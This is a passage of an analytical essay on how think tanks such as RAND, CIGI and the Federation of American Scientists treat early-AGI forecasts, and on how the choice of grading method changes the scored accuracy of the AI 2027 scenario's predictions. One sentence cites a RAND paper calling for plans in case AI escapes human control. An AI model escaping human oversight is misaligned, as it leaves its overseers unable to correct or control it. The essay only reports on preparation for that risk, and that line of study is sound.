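Most of the think tanks treat an early AGI as something to prepare for, without deciding whether it will happen. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare it to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners study even if they think it unlikely. They would rather have forecasts that show how a government's choices change the outcome than a single date for AGI. They draw on a 2011 report for the Center for a New American Security, in which Richard Danzig argued that national-security officials routinely have to act without knowing how a technology will develop.

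The RAND review is of little help with the geopolitics because it excludes comparisons between countries' AI capabilities and strategies. It is also not a wholly independent judgement of AI 2027, since Kokotajlo was among those who gave feedback on the review.

Other specialists at RAND stress different preparations. Mitre (2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*) wants plans ready in case AI escapes human control or China unexpectedly gets ahead. Jackson (2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive strategy. This advice suits a long contest better than one that ends within a year of the first superhuman coder.

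*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, comes closer to a rating. It calls the most challenging possibilities increasingly plausible and urges governments to act on them immediately, though it describes its findings as preliminary. Participants in a meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), including two members of Congress and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, agreed that advanced AI could threaten global stability, even though timelines were uncertain and the idea of AGI was contested.

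A think tank could recommend planning for AI 2027 while considering the scenario very improbable. If a plan costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage, it is worth making whenever the chance of needing it is above 1 per cent.

### How the grading rules change the score

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded progress at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, but the score depends heavily on the method. Seven of the team's 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about compute, where growth was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The team instead averaged the results by category because it considered compute less central to the pace of AI progress.

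The choice greatly affects the later dates. In AI 2027, the theft happens 22 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would happen in February 2028, and at 84 per cent, in June 2027.

The grading covered almost nothing on security, China or governments, since most of those events come later in the story. However, the team judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most, while the scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. With so small a gap, a government would have less reason to choose one company and give it the others' data centres. A foreign spy service would also have several targets of nearly equal value, and could pick the one with the weakest security.

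Political predictions are harder to score than technical ones. Compute can grow at 65 per cent of the expected rate, but two companies either merge or don't, so the score depends heavily on how the grader divides the claims. Five of the geopolitical predictions in AI 2027 were for 2026. If a grader gives full marks for China's lag, its share of compute and the Pentagon's contracts, half a mark for lab security and none for the Chinese merger, the score is 70 per cent. If the grader splits the merger into four claims (the companies share information, DeepCent leads a collective, it uses almost half the country's compute, and most new chips go to one site) and gives no marks for any of them, the score falls to 44 per cent.

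Leaving claims out has a similar effect. Nardo's list of the 2021 forecast's successes omits the American chip restrictions, and including them would have improved the forecast's record on politics.

A fairer method would account for how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the Chinese merger did not happen, someone who gave it a 60 per cent chance would score 0.36, and someone who gave it 95 per cent would score a much worse 0.90. AI 2027 attaches no probability to most of its claims, so a grader can mark the merger prediction wrong but cannot calculate its Brier score.
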